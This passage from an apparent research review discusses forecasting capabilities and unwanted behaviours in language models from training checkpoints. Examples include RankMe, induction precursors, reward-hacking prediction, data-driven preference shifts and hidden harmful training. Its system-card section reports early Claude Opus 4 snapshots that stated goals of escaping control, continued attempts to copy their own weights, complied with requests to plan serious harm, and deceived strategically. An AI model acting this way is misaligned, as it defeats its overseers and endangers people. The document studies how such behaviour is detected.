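Billa argues that RankMe indicates whether a particular capability is coming, but not when it will arrive relative to others. The evidence is weak because RankMe collapses at the start of training for every task. A collapse that always happens by step 1,000 will come before any ability that takes 5,000 steps to learn, even if the two are unrelated. The 49,000-step gap between the collapse and the appearance of logical deduction in Pythia-2.8B therefore mostly reflects how late the model learned that task.

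Cases where a capability never develops are a better test. In Pythia-410M, RankMe on the logical deduction prompts fell to 6.8 at step 32, close to the 7.8 in the larger model. But the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so the collapse would have been a false alarm if used to predict a lasting ability. The smallest of Billa's own models never learned the hardest multiplication problems, and Billa excluded that case when calculating how often RankMe gave a warning.

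RankMe separates easy tasks from hard ones early in training, but among tasks of similar difficulty, it predicts which the model will learn first about as well as chance.

The collapse was also greatest in the layers nearest the output. Billa compared layers at the low point in the four model sizes with 4 to 12 layers, and found this pattern in all 32 combinations of task and model. In the four-layer model, for example, RankMe for modular arithmetic was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Billa sees this as evidence against the idea that features form from the bottom up, and suggests that the upper layers change most because they get the strongest training signal.

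But this comparison shows how far each layer collapsed, not when it learned anything useful. A top layer that sorts all its inputs into a few possible answers may use few directions while the features it depends on are still forming in lower layers. The last layer also stayed compressed after the models had learned the task, so a low RankMe there doesn't by itself indicate an early stage of learning.

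To look for causal evidence of a top-down order, Billa froze one layer of the two-layer model for the first 1,000 steps. With one random seed, the model learned the hardest addition problems 14,000 steps later when the upper layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the lower layer was frozen. With another, freezing either layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence for that order.

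### Evidence found by looking back

The main objection, which Barez and colleagues raise in their survey, is that most of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers apply the measure to old checkpoints after they know the outcome.

A coincidence can easily look like a precursor under these conditions. Suppose a researcher tries 20 measures on three capabilities. None of the measures is related to any of the capabilities, but each has an even chance of moving before each one appears. Any given measure will precede all three capabilities one time in eight. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

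1 − (7/8)^20 = 93%

Studying only runs in which the capability arrived also makes false alarms impossible to count.

Memorisation is a partial exception. Barez and colleagues describe work that uses smaller models, or early checkpoints of the same run, to predict whether a model will memorise a given training text. A missed case is worse than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute. Barez and colleagues consider forecasting underdeveloped for broader capabilities relevant to safety.

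### A forecast fixed in advance

In a prospective test, researchers choose the measure, the threshold and the predicted time before they train the test models. They then count how often the capability appears when predicted, how often it appears without a warning, and how often a warning isn't followed by the capability. The last count requires some models that can't learn the capability.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran such a test for induction. The rule gave a warning when the score of a precursor, the previous-token head that forms the lower half of the induction circuit, reached 0.10. In 30 two-layer transformers differing only in random seed, the models began copying repeated sequences a median of 975 steps after the warning, or about 15% of the training time. Models that triggered the warning earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier, with a rank correlation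 of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

Before testing new models, Howe predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. Some of the new models were blocked from learning induction.

| New condition | Warning based on | Copying appeared when predicted | False alarms in blocked models |
|---|---|---|---|
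| Wider model and less repetition | Previous-token head | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | Previous-token head | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language in which the previous token helps directly | Previous-token head | not the main test | 10 of 10 |
| The same language | Previous-token head and early signs of copying | not the main test | 0 of 10 |

In the third row's language, the previous-token head was useful on its own, so it formed whether or not induction could follow. Bottom-up learning is also more likely when the lower part is useful on its own. This is a serious problem, because a lower part that forms early for this reason is a poor warning that the upper part is coming. In real text the previous word often helps with prediction, so this head would probably be an unreliable precursor there too.

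Also requiring early signs of copying removed the false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. But the test included only ten blocked models. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 26%, a test of that size would find no false alarms about 5% of the time.

The fixed delay also did not hold when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the time between warning and copying 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced the delay with a ratio, predicting that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. A warning at step 5,000 would then mean copying between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a further test with a new learning rate, copying appeared within the predicted range in all five models.

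Public checkpoints show the same basic order. Howe found that the previous-token head in OLMo 2 had passed the threshold after 1 billion tokens, when the model couldn't yet copy. This result covers only the lower head and the copying behaviour, so it doesn't show when the upper head's weights were ready. Public models also can't be used to test the forecast, because the five Pythia models in the study all began to copy at the same checkpoint, which leaves no differences in timing to predict.

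Howe's test is good evidence that forecasting can work for one capability in tiny models when the circuit is known. But most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and laboratories train a frontier model only once, without blocked copies for comparison. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs.

### Predicting unwanted behaviour from the data

The circuit behind an unwanted behaviour is usually unknown, so researchers have tried other signals. In work that Barez and colleagues describe, a model fitted to training statistics, such as how varied the outputs are, predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related check that changes either the formatting or the meaning of a checkpoint's answers and measures which change affects the score more. If better scores come only from features such as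 formatting, the checkpoint is gaming the evaluator. This check finds reward hacking that has already begun, though perhaps before people notice it.

A warning could come even earlier if the training data were enough to predict the behaviour. This is hard to do by inspection, because fine-tuning on apparently harmless data, such as number sequences, can give a model a hidden preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training. They ran the original model on the candidate data and averaged its activations at the last token of each example. They then added this average, h_f, to the model's activations, a, while it answered test questions:

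a' = a + α h_f

The number α sets the strength of the change. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it got the direction right but missed most of the increase, and for New York it predicted a rise where there was a collapse. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o review of the data both found nothing, so even a partial warning was an improvement.

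In a safety test, the method correctly predicted that four datasets would each make the model slightly less safe. But it rated two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of computer code, when the code was riskier. Wang and colleagues also tried several values of α and reported the best result, so the test was not fully a forecast made in advance. The method took about a fifth to a quarter as much computing time as fine-tuning the same model, so it is more useful for deciding which datasets to test further than for approving them.

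### Models that refuse alike but differ inside

Behaviour at one checkpoint can hide differences in earlier training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one model had only safety training, and the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety training. Both models refused almost all harmful requests on a standard test.

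Yang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to list the 20 most readable tokens at each layer and at four points in each response. A language model then judged which tokens named harmful goals or methods relevant to the request. Averaged over the middle and later layers, the lists from models with harmful training contained more of these tokens at all three model sizes, but the largest average difference was only about 0.11 tokens per list. At the first layer, the difference was close to zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 0.26 near the middle layers, while in the other two sizes it peaked closer to the output.

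The measurement depends on the lens. In one run at each size, the difference shrank to 0.05 or less with the logit lens, and at the smallest size it disappeared. The measurement also requires a matched model for comparison. An auditor with a single finished model could count harmful words but wouldn't know what the count would have been if the model had been trained differently. Finding a word with a lens also doesn't show that the model was using it.

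### What a laboratory caught in early snapshots

Laboratories can also test unfinished models directly. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes problems in several snapshots (checkpoints) of Claude Opus 4.

| What testers found | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent behaviour and stated goals such as escaping control | Earliest snapshots | Much rarer in the final model |
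| Imitation of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research | An early snapshot, in rare contexts | Extra measures largely removed it |
| Compliance with system prompts asking for serious harm, such as planning terrorist attacks | Many snapshots, including early release candidates | Largely fixed after several rounds of changes |
| Continuing an apparent attempt to copy the model's own weights to outside servers | Targeted measures came only very late in training | Still largely present in the final model |

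Because Anthropic tested snapshots, it had time to look for causes. It found that the imitation probably came from transcripts of the research, which had ended up in the training data. One of the fixes for the harmful compliance was to restore a dataset that Anthropic had accidentally left out.

The timing mattered for outside testers too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot and found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. It advised against deploying that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic believes the result was largely due to the snapshot's excessive obedience to system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. It had no results from the same tests on the final model, and used similar scenarios of its own to judge that the problem had improved.

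*notes on claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another risk of testing early. When an audit finds many obvious problems, testers have less time to look for subtle ones, and they may blame an obvious problem for behaviour that has a different cause. Testing again after the obvious problems are fixed would address both concerns.

These tests caught behaviour that the snapshots already showed, so they gave a warning before release but not before the behaviour appeared. They are much easier to apply to a new kind of harm because they don't need a known precursor.

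### Why depth can't replace checkpoints

Checkpoints are rare, but estimating a capability's history from the layers of a single model can mislead, because a late layer can hold something that formed early. In Pythia-1B, heads in the last layer already handled subject–verb agreement at step 2,000. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, the harmful training came before the safety training, yet its traces were clearest in the middle and later layers. An earlier layer can also hold something that formed late, such as the symbol in the middle layers of Parley's models.

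A single checkpoint also can't show whether an ability is about to appear. Billa's probes found answers that the models would soon be able to give, while Datta and colleagues' probes found letter counts in finished models that still answered wrongly. In both cases the probes could read the information but the models didn't show the behaviour, so telling the two cases apart required later checkpoints.

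Developers still have to choose which layers to read at each checkpoint. If they read only the layer where a finished model performs a computation, they may miss its first appearance, because different heads often perform it early in training. Reading every layer avoids this problem, but developers must also take readings often enough. Howe found that in the smallest Pythia models, the previous-token head strengthened just one public checkpoint before copying appeared, so a developer relying on checkpoints that far apart would have had almost no time to respond.
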